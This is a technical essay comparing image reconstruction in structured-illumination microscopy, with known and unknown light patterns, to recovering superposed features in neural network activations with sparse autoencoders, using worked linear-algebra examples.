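# Separating superposed features in neural activations with sparsity: what carries over from structured-illumination microscopy

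## The two separation problems and the terms they share

Structured-illumination microscopy (SIM) images fluorescent samples, such as dyed cells, in finer detail than the microscope's lens can transmit. The operator lights the sample with several striped patterns, takes a picture under each one, and computes a single sharper image from the set. Each picture is a sum of several overlapping pieces of information about the sample, which the computation has to separate. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also face a separation problem. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and many researchers think each list is a sum of a few meaningful components, drawn from a set with more components than the list has entries. They want to recover those components but can observe only the sum.

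Both problems amount to solving linear equations with too few measurements, so they share some mathematics. How much carries over depends on which quantities are known and which stay the same across measurements.

### Stripes that a lens cannot pass

Any image can be built by adding striped patterns, with broad stripes for gradual changes in brightness and narrow ones for fine detail. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of stripes per unit of length, and an image's spectrum is the strength of each frequency in it. A lens passes low spatial frequencies and blocks high ones. *Nonlinear structured-illumination microscopy* (Gustafsson, 2005) gives the cutoff, the highest frequency that passes, as k₀ = 2NA/λ, where λ is the wavelength of the observed light and NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Detail finer than the cutoff is absent from an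 evenly lit image, so sharpening the image cannot restore it.

Striped light gets around this because fluorescence multiplies. The brightness of each point is the density of dye there times the intensity of the light falling on it, and when two striped patterns multiply, new stripes appear at the difference and the sum of their frequencies:

cos(a) × cos(b) = ½ cos(a − b) + ½ cos(a + b)

The coarse stripes at the difference frequency are moiré fringes, like those seen where two net curtains overlap. Gustafsson projected stripes 0.20 micrometres apart, or five per micrometre, close to the finest that the lens could produce. Suppose the sample itself has seven stripes per micrometre, too fine for the lens. Under that light, it gives off fringes at two per micrometre and at twelve. The lens can't pass the finer fringes, but it passes the coarser ones, whose strength and position depend on those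 of the sample's stripes. Someone who knows the light pattern can therefore work out the sample's stripes from the coarse fringes.

A light pattern with spatial frequency k₁ makes a sample frequency k visible if the difference between k and k₁ is below the cutoff k₀, which extends the microscope's reach to k₀ + k₁. The pattern also has to pass through optics, and diffraction limits it in much the same way, so k₁ cannot go much above k₀ and the gain stops at about a factor of two. The nonlinear method in the paper's title goes further by exciting the dye so strongly that its response contains finer stripes than the light does. Gustafsson traces the idea of gaining lateral resolution from light patterns to a 1963 proposal by Lukosz and Marchand.

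The sample may also have real structure at two stripes per micrometre, which appears at exactly the same place in the image's spectrum as the fringes. TU Delft's course text *Structured illumination microscopy* shows that sinusoidal light produces three copies of the sample's whole spectrum, one in place and two shifted in opposite directions. Each copy is called a band, and the camera records the sum of whatever parts of the bands fall below the cutoff. One picture is not enough to separate three bands, so the operator moves the illumination stripes sideways and takes more.

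### Features as directions

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the vector that runs from layer to layer has 512 entries for each word or word fragment. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things in the text rather than to one recognisable property.

The usual solution is to look for directions instead of single entries. A feature is then a hidden variable that the network represents by one direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction, and when several features are present, their contributions add. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse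 codes*, gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the first two added up to roughly the activations for the third. The same held for ten further examples, but not for the raw pixels. This is a small test of an approximate rule, but everything else about features depends on that rule.

A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. Because the directions overlap a little, the features interfere, and one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If most features are absent from most inputs, active features rarely collide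 and interference is low.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

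The idea predates 2022. Elhage and colleagues credit earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings. The toy models added a case where the features are known, because the experimenters put them there, and where superposition plainly occurs. Elhage and colleagues are careful about how far this describes large networks, and they consider three definitions of "feature" without committing firmly to any. There is now some evidence against the simplest picture, in which each feature is a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports language-model representations of days and months that lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, although correlated one-direction features could also produce such a circle.

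### The two equations side by side

A forward model is the equation that gives the measurement in terms of the hidden quantity. For the microscope, in the form that Labouesse, Negash and colleagues (2016), in *Joint reconstruction strategy for structured illumination microscopy with unknown illuminations*, use, it is

y_m = H(I_m × ρ) + noise, for patterns m = 1, …, M

Here ρ is the sample, meaning the density of dye at every point, and I_m is the m-th illumination pattern, which multiplies ρ point by point. H is the blur of the lens, which removes everything above the cutoff, and y_m is the picture. For the network it is

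y_i = D z_i + noise, for inputs i = 1, …, n

where y_i is the activation vector for the i-th input. D is the dictionary, a matrix with one column for each feature direction, and z_i is the code, the list of how strong each feature is for that input. Most entries of a code are zero. The non-zero ones form its support, and their number is the sparsity k.

| | Microscope | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | picture y_m | activation vector y_i |
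| Hidden quantity | sample ρ | code z_i |
| Mixing | light pattern I_m, then blur H | dictionary D |
| Same in every measurement | ρ and H | D |
| Different in every measurement | I_m, which the operator chooses | z_i, which depends on the input |

The two equations look alike, but they differ in how their unknowns change as data is added. If the light pattern is known, multiplying by it and blurring the result is a single known linear operation, A_m, so y_m = A_m ρ + noise. A second picture therefore adds equations about the same ρ, whereas a second activation vector depends on a different code. With 512-entry activations and a dictionary of 1,024 features, each new input supplies 512 equations and adds 1,024 unknowns. Even if D were known, a thousand inputs would leave 512,000 more unknowns than equations. More data can help to determine D, which all the inputs share, but each code still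 has 512 more unknowns than equations.

The noise terms also differ. The microscope's term covers electronic noise and errors in the model of the optics, while the network's covers whatever part of the activation is not a sparse sum of directions. That part may well be structure the network uses, such as the circles that represent days and months.

### What a sum leaves open

Suppose two numbers, a and b, are unknown, and we can measure only their sum, a + b = 10. The numbers could be 7 and 3, 4 and 6, or 12 and −2, because adding any amount to a and subtracting the same amount from b doesn't change the sum. The set of all changes that leave the measurement the same is called the null space.

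In a microscope, the null space of H consists of every pattern of stripes finer than the cutoff. Labouesse and colleagues show that when the light patterns are unknown and the reconstruction uses no further assumption about signs, one can add arbitrary detail above the cutoff to the solution and it will fit the pictures equally well. For a network, any dictionary D with more columns than rows has a null space, but finding it requires knowing D. Shi and colleagues give an example in which three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation as an input with none.

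One remedy is to measure a different combination of the same two numbers. If a + b = 10 and the second measurement gives a − b = 4, then a = 7 and b = 3. Measuring a + b a hundred times would only average out the noise. SIM with known light works this way, by taking measurements that combine the unknowns differently.

The other remedy is to assume something about the answer. Assuming that a and b cannot be negative rules out 12 and −2, but still allows every non-negative pair that sums to 10. If the sum were zero, the same assumption would force both numbers to be zero. Positivity therefore constrains the answer most where the measurement is dark. Sparsity, here the assumption that only one of the two numbers is non-zero, reduces the infinitely many answers to two, 10 and 0 or 0 and 10, but doesn't determine which is correct.

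With more measurements, sparsity can be enough to determine the answer. Suppose there are three unknowns, a, b and c, and two measurements, a + c = 3 and b + c = 3. If only one unknown is non-zero, it must be c = 3. The answer is then identifiable, meaning that the data and the sparsity assumption together determine it. It can still be wrong, because a = 3, b = 3, c = 0 fits the measurements equally well, and nothing in the data would show that this was the true solution. For larger problems, there are theorems on when a sparse answer is unique, and their conditions depend on the dictionary as well as on k.

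### The sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for finding features in this way is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. In the basic version, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an encoder computes the code in a single pass as z = ReLU(Dᵀy + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned list of offsets. A decoder rebuilds the activation as ŷ = Dz. Training adjusts D and b to minimise the loss ‖y − ŷ‖² + α‖z‖₁ over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the absolute feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant α sets how strongly. The columns of D have fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the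 columns longer and the strengths smaller. An older approach uses the same kind of loss but finds the code for each activation by solving a separate optimisation problem. This per-input inference takes far more computation, but Klindt and colleagues point to results showing that the SAE's faster one-pass encoder produces less accurate codes.

### Four questions for any such problem

The equations suggest what to ask of any method that claims to separate a sum into its parts.

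1. Is the mixing known? In ordinary SIM it largely is, since the optics determine H and the operator sets the stripes, although their exact position and spacing may need estimating from the pictures. In a trained network D is unknown. This matters for borrowing theorems, because compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse quantities from few measurements, takes the mixing matrix as given. Klindt and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic for networks and turn to sparse coding, which has to estimate the matrix along with the codes.

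2. Is the same hidden thing measured repeatedly? A sample that holds still under several light patterns is. The code behind a single activation vector ordinarily is not.

3. What is assumed sparse? Ordinary SIM assumes nothing of the kind. Other methods in microscopy assume that the sample is mostly dark, or that the light is, and an SAE assumes that few features are active at once. These are claims about different objects, and evidence for one of them is no evidence for the others.

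4. Can the answer be checked? A microscopist can image something whose structure is already known, as Gustafsson did with fluorescent beads 50 nanometres across. For a trained language model, Elhage and colleagues note, there is no ground truth for what the features are. A good reconstruction cannot stand in for one, because two codes that differ by an element of the null space reconstruct the activation equally well.

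## Known light patterns: separating three overlapping bands with three images

Standard SIM goes back to two methods. Heintzmann and Cremer published laterally modulated excitation microscopy in 1999. In 2000, Gustafsson built a microscope around a diffraction grating and provided a way of combining the images that is still widely used, according to *Superresolution structured illumination microscopy reconstruction algorithms* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). Both methods take several images with the stripes in different positions and then solve a small set of linear equations.

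### Why each picture contains three bands

Along one direction x, the striped light has the intensity

I(x) = 1 + c cos(2πk₁x + φ)

where k₁ is again the spatial frequency of the stripes. The contrast c runs from 0 for even light to 1 for stripes with complete darkness between them. The phase φ gives the position of the stripes, and a change of 360 degrees moves them by one full period.

A set of stripes in an image has a position as well as a strength, so each entry in a spectrum is a complex number, which holds both. Multiplying the entry by e^{iφ} keeps the strength and turns the position through the angle φ. A cosine is half the sum of two such complex waves, and multiplying the sample by one of them slides its whole spectrum up by k₁, while the other slides it down. The lens then multiplies the entry at each frequency f by a number H(f), which falls from 1 at zero frequency to 0 at the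 cutoff. If R is the spectrum of the sample, the spectrum of the picture is

Y(f) = H(f) × [R(f) + (c/2) e^{iφ} R(f − k₁) + (c/2) e^{−iφ} R(f + k₁)]

Take the earlier example, with five stripes of light per micrometre and a sample that has detail at seven. At f = 2, the three terms in the bracket are R(2), R(−3) and R(7). An entry at −3 describes the same stripes as the entry at 3, so the picture's entry at two stripes per micrometre mixes the sample's detail at 2, 3 and 7. Call these contributions B₂, B₃ and B₇, with the factor H(2) already included:

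Y = B₂ + (c/2) e^{iφ} B₃ + (c/2) e^{−iφ} B₇

B₇ is the detail too fine for the lens to resolve. Moving the stripes changes φ, which rotates B₃ and B₇ in opposite directions but doesn't change B₂, so each new position gives a different mixture of the same three numbers.

### Solving the system

Suppose the contrast is 1 and the true values are B₂ = 10, B₃ = 4 and B₇ = 2. Phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees give three equations, one per row. The coefficients come from the idealised matrix in TU Delft's course text.

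| Phase | Times B₂ | Times B₃ | Times B₇ | Measured Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 120° | 1 | −0.25 + 0.43i | −0.25 − 0.43i | 8.5 + 0.87i |
| 240° | 1 | −0.25 − 0.43i | −0.25 + 0.43i | 8.5 − 0.87i |

Adding the three rows cancels the B₃ and B₇ terms and leaves 3B₂ = 30, so B₂ = 10. Turning each measurement back by its own phase before adding lines up the B₃ terms and cancels the other two, which gives 1.5B₃ = 6 and B₃ = 4. Turning the measurements the other way gives 1.5B₇ = 3 and B₇ = 2. The computer repeats this at every frequency to recover the three complete bands.

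Gustafsson, Shao and colleagues (2008), in *Three-Dimensional Resolution Doubling in Wide-Field Fluorescence Microscopy by Structured Illumination*, state that separating N bands requires at least N phases. They also warn that a badly chosen set of phases can make the matrix ill-conditioned or singular. If the matrix is singular, the equations are not independent and have no unique solution. An ill-conditioned matrix means the equations are nearly dependent, so a small error in the data can cause a large error in the answer.

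Closely spaced phases make the separation very sensitive to error. With phases of 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the three measurements are 13, 12.95 + 0.17i and 12.82 + 0.34i, which barely differ. The equations still give 10, 4 and 2 if the data are perfect. But if the second measurement is too high by 0.1, less than one per cent, B₂ comes out at about 3.5 instead of 10, and the strength of B₇ at about 8.6 instead of 2. With evenly spaced phases, the same error would shift B₂ by 0.03 and B₇ by 0.07. For random noise of equal size in every image, the two shifted side bands are about 70 times as noisy with the close phases as with evenly spaced ones.

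The condition number summarises this sensitivity as the largest factor by which solving the equations can increase a relative error. Brudanin, Rieger and Stallinga (2026) note in *Generalized low-pass filtering in structured illumination microscopy and spatial domain reconstructions* that it equals 1, the best possible value, for evenly spaced phases. For phases of 0, 10 and 20 degrees, it is about 290. Both values are for the matrix without the contrast factor.

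Faint stripes make the recovered side bands noisier. The side bands are multiplied by c/2 in the image, where c is the stripe contrast, so recovering them means multiplying by 2/c, which amplifies the noise along with the signal. At a contrast of 0.2, the side bands are five times as noisy as at a contrast of 1, even with perfect phases, while the noise in the central band does not change. Microscopists therefore try to keep the contrast high. For example, Gustafsson and colleagues rotated a polariser together with the grating, because the beams interfere most strongly when their polarisations match.

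### Putting the bands back

After separating the bands, the computer still has to move them to their correct positions in the sample's spectrum. B₇, for example, came from the picture's entry at two stripes per micrometre and has to move to seven. Once in place, the bands partly overlap. The sample's detail at three stripes per micrometre, for instance, reaches the camera twice, in the central band at f = 3 and in a side band at f = 2.

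The usual way to combine such duplicates is a Wiener filter, a weighted average that trusts each reading according to how well the optics transmitted it. If band j transmits a given sample frequency with strength h_j and delivers the reading b_j, the estimate is

R_est = Σ h_j b_j / (Σ h_j² + w²)

for real h_j. For a side band, h_j includes the factor c/2. Suppose the true strength at three stripes per micrometre is 8, and the central band transmits it with h = 0.3 and the side band with h = 0.25. The readings are 2.4 and 2, and with w = 0 the formula returns 1.22/0.1525 = 8.

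The constant w² matters where transmission is poor. Near the edge of the extended range, a single band might transmit with h = 0.02, so undoing the loss completely would multiply the noise by 50. With w² = 0.01, the filter multiplies the noise by only about 2, but it also reduces a true strength of 8 to about 0.3. Raising w therefore suppresses more noise but erases more fine detail. Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted w by trial and multiplied the result by a taper that fades out the highest frequencies.

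*Electron-beam patterned calibration structures for structured illumination microscopy* varied w and the taper while imaging manufactured shapes, and found that the choice of settings could hide or exaggerate small features.

### The twofold limit, for any sample

Since the side bands extend the reach from k₀ to k₀ + k₁, the gain in resolution is

(k₀ + k₁)/k₀ = 1 + k₁/k₀

If the same lens projects the stripes and collects the fluorescence, k₁/k₀ can be at most the emitted wavelength divided by the illuminating wavelength. Dyes emit at slightly longer wavelengths than they absorb. For green beads that absorb at 488 nanometres and emit at 520, resolution can improve by a factor of at most 1 + 520/488, or about 2.07. It improves only along the direction in which the light varies, so the operator rotates the stripes and repeats the process, typically taking nine images across three orientations.

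The derivation doesn't depend on what the sample looks like. A crowded cell and a few isolated beads lead to the same equations with the same number of unknowns, and the method doesn't assume sparsity or even positivity. Gustafsson and colleagues deliberately left out such assumptions so that nobody could confuse newly measured detail with detail an algorithm had extrapolated. Because their reconstruction is linear, a bead in a cluster comes out the same shape as a bead on its own.

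The method requires known patterns and a sample that stays still during imaging. If the patterns are unknown, each image adds new unknowns, and counting equations is no longer enough to show whether the bands can be separated. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent to a known pattern would be a known change to the input. Keeping the sample still can also be difficult, because the three-dimensional version has five bands and three orientations and so takes 15 images at each depth. A thick sample can require more than a thousand images.

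The 2008 experiments support the theory. The lens alone could resolve nothing finer than about 207 nanometres at the red wavelength used, but the reconstruction separated two beads 125 nanometres apart. In maize, paired chromosomes appeared as two parallel strands about 170 to 180 nanometres apart, where an ordinary microscope shows one. Unpaired chromosomes in the same nucleus served as a control. They appeared as single strands, which showed that the reconstruction was not doubling every line.

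### When the assumed phase is wrong

In the worked example, if the second set of stripes was really at 130 degrees but the calculation used 120, the solved strengths would be 9.86, 4.09 and 2.21 instead of 10, 4 and 2. The side bands have leaked into each other and into the centre, and the weakest band, which carries the fine detail, is 11 per cent too strong. This error can't be detected from the three measurements, because three independent equations in three unknowns always have an exact solution, even when the assumed angle is wrong.

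If every phase is off by the same amount, the bands separate cleanly, but the side bands are put back in the wrong position. An offset of 180 degrees reverses their sign, so fine lines that should be bright appear dark.

Changes in brightness between pictures cause a different error. If the central band has strength 10, the side bands are zero, and the dye has faded by five per cent in the second picture only, the equations give each side band a strength of about 0.33. When the computer moves this false signal by k₁, the sample's average brightness turns into a faint copy of the illumination stripes. Schaefer, Schuster and Schaffer studied these leftover stripes in 2004 and attributed most of the artefacts to changes in illumination and detection intensity during acquisition, according to their abstract, which ZEISS Campus reproduces.

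Overlapping bands can be checked against each other, which is impossible with a single frequency. Detail at three stripes per micrometre appears in two bands, and the two readings should agree after correction for the optics. Gustafsson and colleagues slid one band across the other to find the pattern frequency at which they matched best, then used the remaining mismatch to calculate the starting phase and the contrast. They relied on hardware for the steps between phases, using a sensor to control the grating's position to within nanometres. Only a few numbers in the "known" pattern therefore have to be estimated, and they apply to the whole image.

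### The 2016 dispute over nonlinear SIM

Nonlinear SIM uses the dye's response to produce finer stripes, which add more bands, but the outer bands are weak. In 2015 Li and colleagues published a version in *Science* that uses light-switchable proteins. According to the abstract on the Janelia research campus website, it reached a resolution of 62 nanometres for about 20 to 40 frames. A variant with stronger switching had a nominal resolution of 45 nanometres.

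The following year *Science* printed an objection by Sahl, Balzarotti and colleagues, *Comment on “Extended-resolution structured illumination imaging of endocytic and cytoskeletal dynamics”*. They argued that the processing created artefacts that were "either difficult or impossible to disentangle from real features". In dim regions of the published images, filaments of the protein actin seemed to break up at regular intervals. The spectrum of one such region had ten evenly arranged peaks at the frequency of the first side bands. Filtering out that frequency and all higher ones removed the false pattern, but also the fine detail the method was meant to reveal. Sahl and colleagues also complained that Li and colleagues had calculated their resolution figures from theory and had not demonstrated them on the images.

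The ten peaks match the five stripe orientations that Li and colleagues used, each with a side band in two opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect actin to share that geometry. This is good evidence that the periodic texture was false, but it doesn't show how much of the other fine detail was real. The critics had a stake in the argument, since they worked on rival methods that Li and colleagues had described as ill-equipped for studying living cells without disturbing them. Li and Betzig published a response to the comment in *Science*.

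### Telling noise from structure

Five years later, Smith, Slotman and colleagues (2021) cited this exchange in *Structured illumination microscopy with noise-controlled image reconstructions* as a sign of wider confusion. They attributed the confusion to the mathematical complexity of the reconstruction, settings with no clear physical meaning, and the lack of an unambiguous way to separate signal from noise. To isolate the effect of noise, they imaged the same chemically fixed cell ten times in low light and reconstructed each set of images separately. Since the cell had not changed, differences between the ten results had to come from noise.

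Camera noise starts out spread evenly over all frequencies. A standard reconstruction concentrated it at intermediate frequencies, producing small twirls that a viewer could mistake for structure. Lowering w made the twirls stronger. Smith and colleagues derived a formula that predicts this noise from the optics and the light patterns, and its predictions agreed well with the variation across the ten repeats.

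In the formula, w and the taper act as a filter, which multiplies signal and noise by the same factor at any one frequency and so leaves their ratio unchanged. Adjusting them changes how the image looks but not how much it reveals about the sample. Smith and colleagues therefore proposed filters with no settings for the user to adjust. Their "true-Wiener" version estimates the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency and sets w accordingly. A "flat-noise" version makes the noise equal at all frequencies, which removes the twirls but loses some contrast. They also map the fraction of each region that is probably noise, and call the problem severe where that fraction exceeds 0.4.

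Their measured improvement in resolution fell short of 1 + k₁/k₀. They estimated resolution by finding the finest scale at which independent reconstructions still agreed. In the low-light cell, resolution improved from 239 to 149 nanometres, a factor of 1.6, although the optics in principle allowed 103. They attributed part of the shortfall to the thickness of the sample, which reduced the effective contrast of the stripes.

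Agreement between repeats tests only for random noise, because an error that recurs every time will pass. Smith and colleagues found this with a neural network trained to turn ordinary images into SIM-like ones. With one choice of pixel size, its output scored 123 nanometres, better than SIM, but was largely inaccurate. A wrongly assumed phase that stayed the same in all ten repeats would also pass the test.

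Brudanin and colleagues proved that the standard least-squares method gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio any linear reconstruction can reach at every frequency. Once separated, the bands act as independent noisy readings of the same sample, and the method averages them, weighting each by how strongly the optics transmit it. A faster method multiplies each image by its own light pattern and adds up the results. At high frequencies, where typically only one band carries any signal, the faster method still collects noise from all three, so its signal-to-noise ratio (measured in power) is about a third of the least-squares method's. Smoothing the images first with a filter nine pixels wide recovers nearly all of the loss.

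In simulations from the same analysis, a distorted lens lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, but weighting the bands as if the lens were perfect lowered it hardly any further. The exact weights matter little as long as they exclude noise from frequencies the lens cannot pass. Phase errors matter more because they put signal in the wrong band.

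## Unknown light patterns: what positivity, sparse light and statistics can recover

Standard SIM depends on knowing where the light falls, but a thick sample can distort the stripes enough to make the assumed pattern wrong. In 2012, Mudry and colleagues published blind structured illumination microscopy, or blind-SIM, which treats the light patterns as unknown and computes them along with the sample. They also promoted the use of speckle, the random pattern of bright and dark grains that forms when laser light passes through something like frosted glass. Speckle is much easier to produce than precise stripes, but the exact pattern at the sample is unknown.

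The forward model is still y_m = H(I_m × ρ) + noise, but each new picture now adds an unknown pattern as well as new equations. Doubling the resolution in two dimensions means recovering four times as many frequencies as the lens passes. Each picture therefore supplies roughly one equation for every four unknowns, and taking more pictures doesn't improve that ratio.

### Solving for the sample and the light together

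Blind-SIM makes up for the missing equations with two assumptions. *High-speed blind structured illumination microscopy via unsupervised algorithm unrolling* (Burns, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them along with the original algorithm. The first is that the patterns average to even light of a known brightness I₀. For random patterns this is only approximately true, and the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of patterns. With speckle, whose brightness typically varies by as much as its mean, the error is about 10 per cent for 100 patterns.

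The other assumption is that neither the sample nor the light can be negative. Mudry and colleagues enforced this by writing each as the square of another quantity. The computer starts from a guess, then repeatedly adjusts its estimates of the sample and every light pattern to reduce the total squared difference between the real pictures and those the forward model predicts.

Labouesse and colleagues posed the same problem more simply by solving for the product q_m = I_m × ρ, the light the sample gives off under pattern m. Each picture is then y_m = H q_m + noise, with q_m ≥ 0, and the computer can process the pictures one at a time. Averaging the products and dividing by the average illumination I₀ gives the sample. For example, if a point gives off 0, 6, 2 and 4 units in four pictures and the average illumination there is 1, its density is 3. Treating the pictures separately loses nothing,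 because when the patterns can take any shape, any set of non-negative products is consistent with some sample.

In this form, the equation for a picture has the same structure as the one for an activation vector, y_i = D z_i + noise. The known blur H corresponds to the unknown dictionary D, and the product q_m corresponds to the code z_i.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Without positivity, the problem has infinitely many solutions. Given any set of products that reproduces the pictures, we can add stripes finer than the cutoff to each product without changing the predicted pictures, because the lens removes those stripes. The estimated sample is the average of the products divided by I₀, so it changes by the average of the added stripes divided by I₀. Dividing each new product by the new sample gives new light patterns that still average to I₀. The altered sample therefore fits the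 data exactly as well as the original and still satisfies the even-light assumption.

The simplest choice is to add no stripes. The result is then the average of all the pictures with the blur undone up to the cutoff, which is the same image an evenly lit microscope gives. Least squares alone therefore gains no resolution, however many patterns the operator uses. Known patterns prevent this, because all the altered products would have to come from one sample multiplied by those patterns.

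### Light that reaches zero

Positivity limits what one can add to a product. Adding stripes that swing between −3 and +3 doesn't make a product negative if it is at least 3 everywhere. But if the product is zero across a region wider than one stripe, even the faintest stripes would make it negative somewhere. Patterns built from many frequencies might still be positive in the dark regions and negative only in the bright ones, so dark regions rule out many false answers but not always all of them.

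Labouesse and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 200 speckle patterns and a star-shaped sample. In one run, they added 3 to every pattern so that the light never came near zero. The reconstruction showed no gain in resolution and was almost identical to the sharpened image from even light. In the other run, they subtracted 0.2 from every pattern and set negative values to zero, and the gain returned. In speckle with a mean of 1, about 18 per cent of the area is dimmer than 0.2, so this change would make that share of the field completely dark.

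The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the simulation set the noise relative to the total signal, so the patterns with the added constant had more noise relative to the varying part of the light. But the noise was only about 1 per cent of the signal, and the null-space argument predicts the loss even without noise.

Adding a constant to known stripes would do much less harm. It would lower their contrast and make the side bands noisier, but the equations would still have a unique solution. Labouesse, Allain and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction in *Fluorescence Blind Structured Illumination Microscopy*, where they write that standard SIM only needs patterns with a broad range of frequencies, while blind-SIM needs patterns that frequently black out parts of the sample.

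The product of the sample and the light pattern has to be sparse, and the light can make it sparse even if the sample is not. A densely labelled cell is acceptable as long as each pattern leaves much of it dark and different patterns leave different parts dark.

Donoho and colleagues published a theorem in 1992 about recovering mostly black images, but practical light patterns hardly ever meet its conditions. As Labouesse and colleagues apply it, the number of lit points must be less than half the number of independent measurements in a picture. Ideally, the lit points should also be more than λ/(2NA) apart, roughly the finest distance the lens can resolve. With one measurement for every four points, fewer than one point in eight may be lit. Speckle and stripes light far more than that. Blind-SIM still improves resolution, but the evidence for how much comes from simulations and test samples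 rather than a proof.

Since positivity can leave several answers, Labouesse and colleagues add a penalty to the squared error:

α Σ |q| + β Σ q²

The first term is the same sparsity penalty as in an SAE's loss, applied to the products. The second ensures that only one answer minimises the total. The penalty determines which of the equally good fits is selected, so positivity and the data alone still don't identify the sample. The result depends heavily on α. Labouesse and colleagues tried several values and kept the reconstruction that looked best, which is a weak safeguard when the true sample is unknown.

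### Stripes, speckle and real beads

In further simulations, the same algorithm worked without being given the stripe patterns. Labouesse and colleagues set the stripe frequency at 80 per cent of the lens's cutoff and used three orientations with six positions each. Resolution clearly improved, even when simulated lens defects warped the stripes, but the images were worse than with known light. Cutting the positions from six to three per orientation caused some artefacts, which they attribute at least partly to dark lines that no longer covered the sample evenly.

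When they raised the stripe frequency to 120 per cent of the cutoff, almost all the gain disappeared. The lens blocks stripes that fine, so the picture no longer shows where the dark lines fell. If the light were known and the operator could project such stripes, they would be an advantage, with a gain of 2.2 by the formula 1 + k₁/k₀.

About 200 speckle patterns gave results comparable to about nine regular stripe patterns. Random patterns take many pictures to cover the sample evenly with dark areas, which stripes can do systematically. With ten speckle patterns, the algorithm recovered the sample only in the few places that happened to be brightly lit.

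The size of the speckle grains also matters. Grains larger than the smallest distance the lens can resolve made the result worse, and grains half that size made it better. But speckle so fine that neighbouring points were uncorrelated hardly helped, because many bright spots then fell within that distance. Speckle contains a range of frequencies, some of which pass through the lens even when the finest do not. That may be why moderately fine speckle helped when fine stripes didn't.

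Labouesse and colleagues also imaged real fluorescent beads, 100 nanometres across, under 100 speckle patterns. The closest pair they could separate was 104 nanometres apart, about a fifth of the 520-nanometre wavelength they collected. For the same lens, λ/(2NA) is about 175 nanometres. The method therefore works on a real microscope, but beads on a dark background are an easy case because the sample is already sparse. The experiment doesn't show that dark patches in the light would be enough for a crowded sample.

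Blind-SIM is likely to work less well in thick samples, where it would be most useful because the operator has the least control over the patterns. Light from above and below the focal plane adds a haze to every picture, and Labouesse and colleagues expect this to destroy the gain because the light then never reaches zero. The haze would act much like the added constant of 3. Modelling it as a smooth background, or reconstructing the whole volume in three dimensions, might help.

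Reconstruction was also slow, a problem Burns and colleagues have largely solved. Their version runs only six rounds of adjustment, with a small neural network modifying each one. It reconstructs a 256-by-256-pixel image in about 10 milliseconds, compared with one to three seconds for the faster conventional algorithms on the same hardware. In simulations it roughly doubled the resolution, and with live cells it produced up to 50 images per second.

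Burns and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the pictures, without showing it any true samples. Networks trained on pairs of blurred and sharp images did worse on unfamiliar structures. For example, after training on small round pits in cell membranes, they added dots to images of the endoplasmic reticulum, a quite different structure. Training the network to reproduce the pictures avoids that source of error, but it can't penalise false detail that fits the pictures equally well. The method also checks its estimate against the forward model in every round, which an SAE's one-pass encoder doesn't do.

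### Replacing the patterns with their statistics

Another approach uses the variation between pictures without trying to find the individual patterns. Suppose two points are so close together that the camera records only their combined brightness. Their densities, a and b, add up to 10, and the average light is 1, so the average brightness is 10 however the density is divided. But the brightness changes from picture to picture, and the size of those changes depends on how the density is divided.

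Say the light at each point has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two points, which measures how far their light rises and falls together, is 0.5. The variance of the combined brightness is then

a² + b² + 2 × 0.5 × ab = (a + b)² − ab = 100 − ab

A measured variance of 79 gives ab = 21, so the densities are 7 and 3. Densities of 5 and 5 would have given the same average brightness but a variance of 75. We can't tell from the variance which point has the density of 7. If the light at the two points always rose and fell together, the variance would be 100 however the density was divided between them, so we couldn't use it to find the two densities.

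Idier, Labouesse and colleagues (2017), in *On the super-resolution capacity of imagers using unknown speckle illuminations*, worked out when the statistics of a whole image leave no such ambiguity. They use the covariance between every pair of pixels, which is

Γ = H R G R H + Γ_noise

Here R is a diagonal matrix of the sample's densities, and G is the covariance of the light. If G is known, the sample is the only unknown. More pictures give a more accurate Γ without adding unknowns, because the individual patterns do not appear in the equation. This is compatible with the null-space argument, because a sample with false detail can still fit every picture, but only with light patterns that have the wrong statistics.

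The sample appears twice in the formula, so the equation is quadratic, and quadratic equations often have more than one solution. To get round this, Idier and colleagues subtract the noise covariance, undo the blur and multiply on both sides by the square root of G. The result is S², where

S = G^½ R G^½

The number 9 has two square roots, but only one is positive. Similarly, S² has only one square root that is positive semi-definite, the matrix equivalent of non-negative. S must be that root, because densities can't be negative. The data therefore determine S, and S depends linearly on the sample.

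In the frequency domain, each entry of S contains the sample's spectrum at the sum of two speckle frequencies. If the speckle's highest frequency is ν_spec, these sums extend up to 2ν_spec, so the covariance determines the sample's spectrum up to that frequency.

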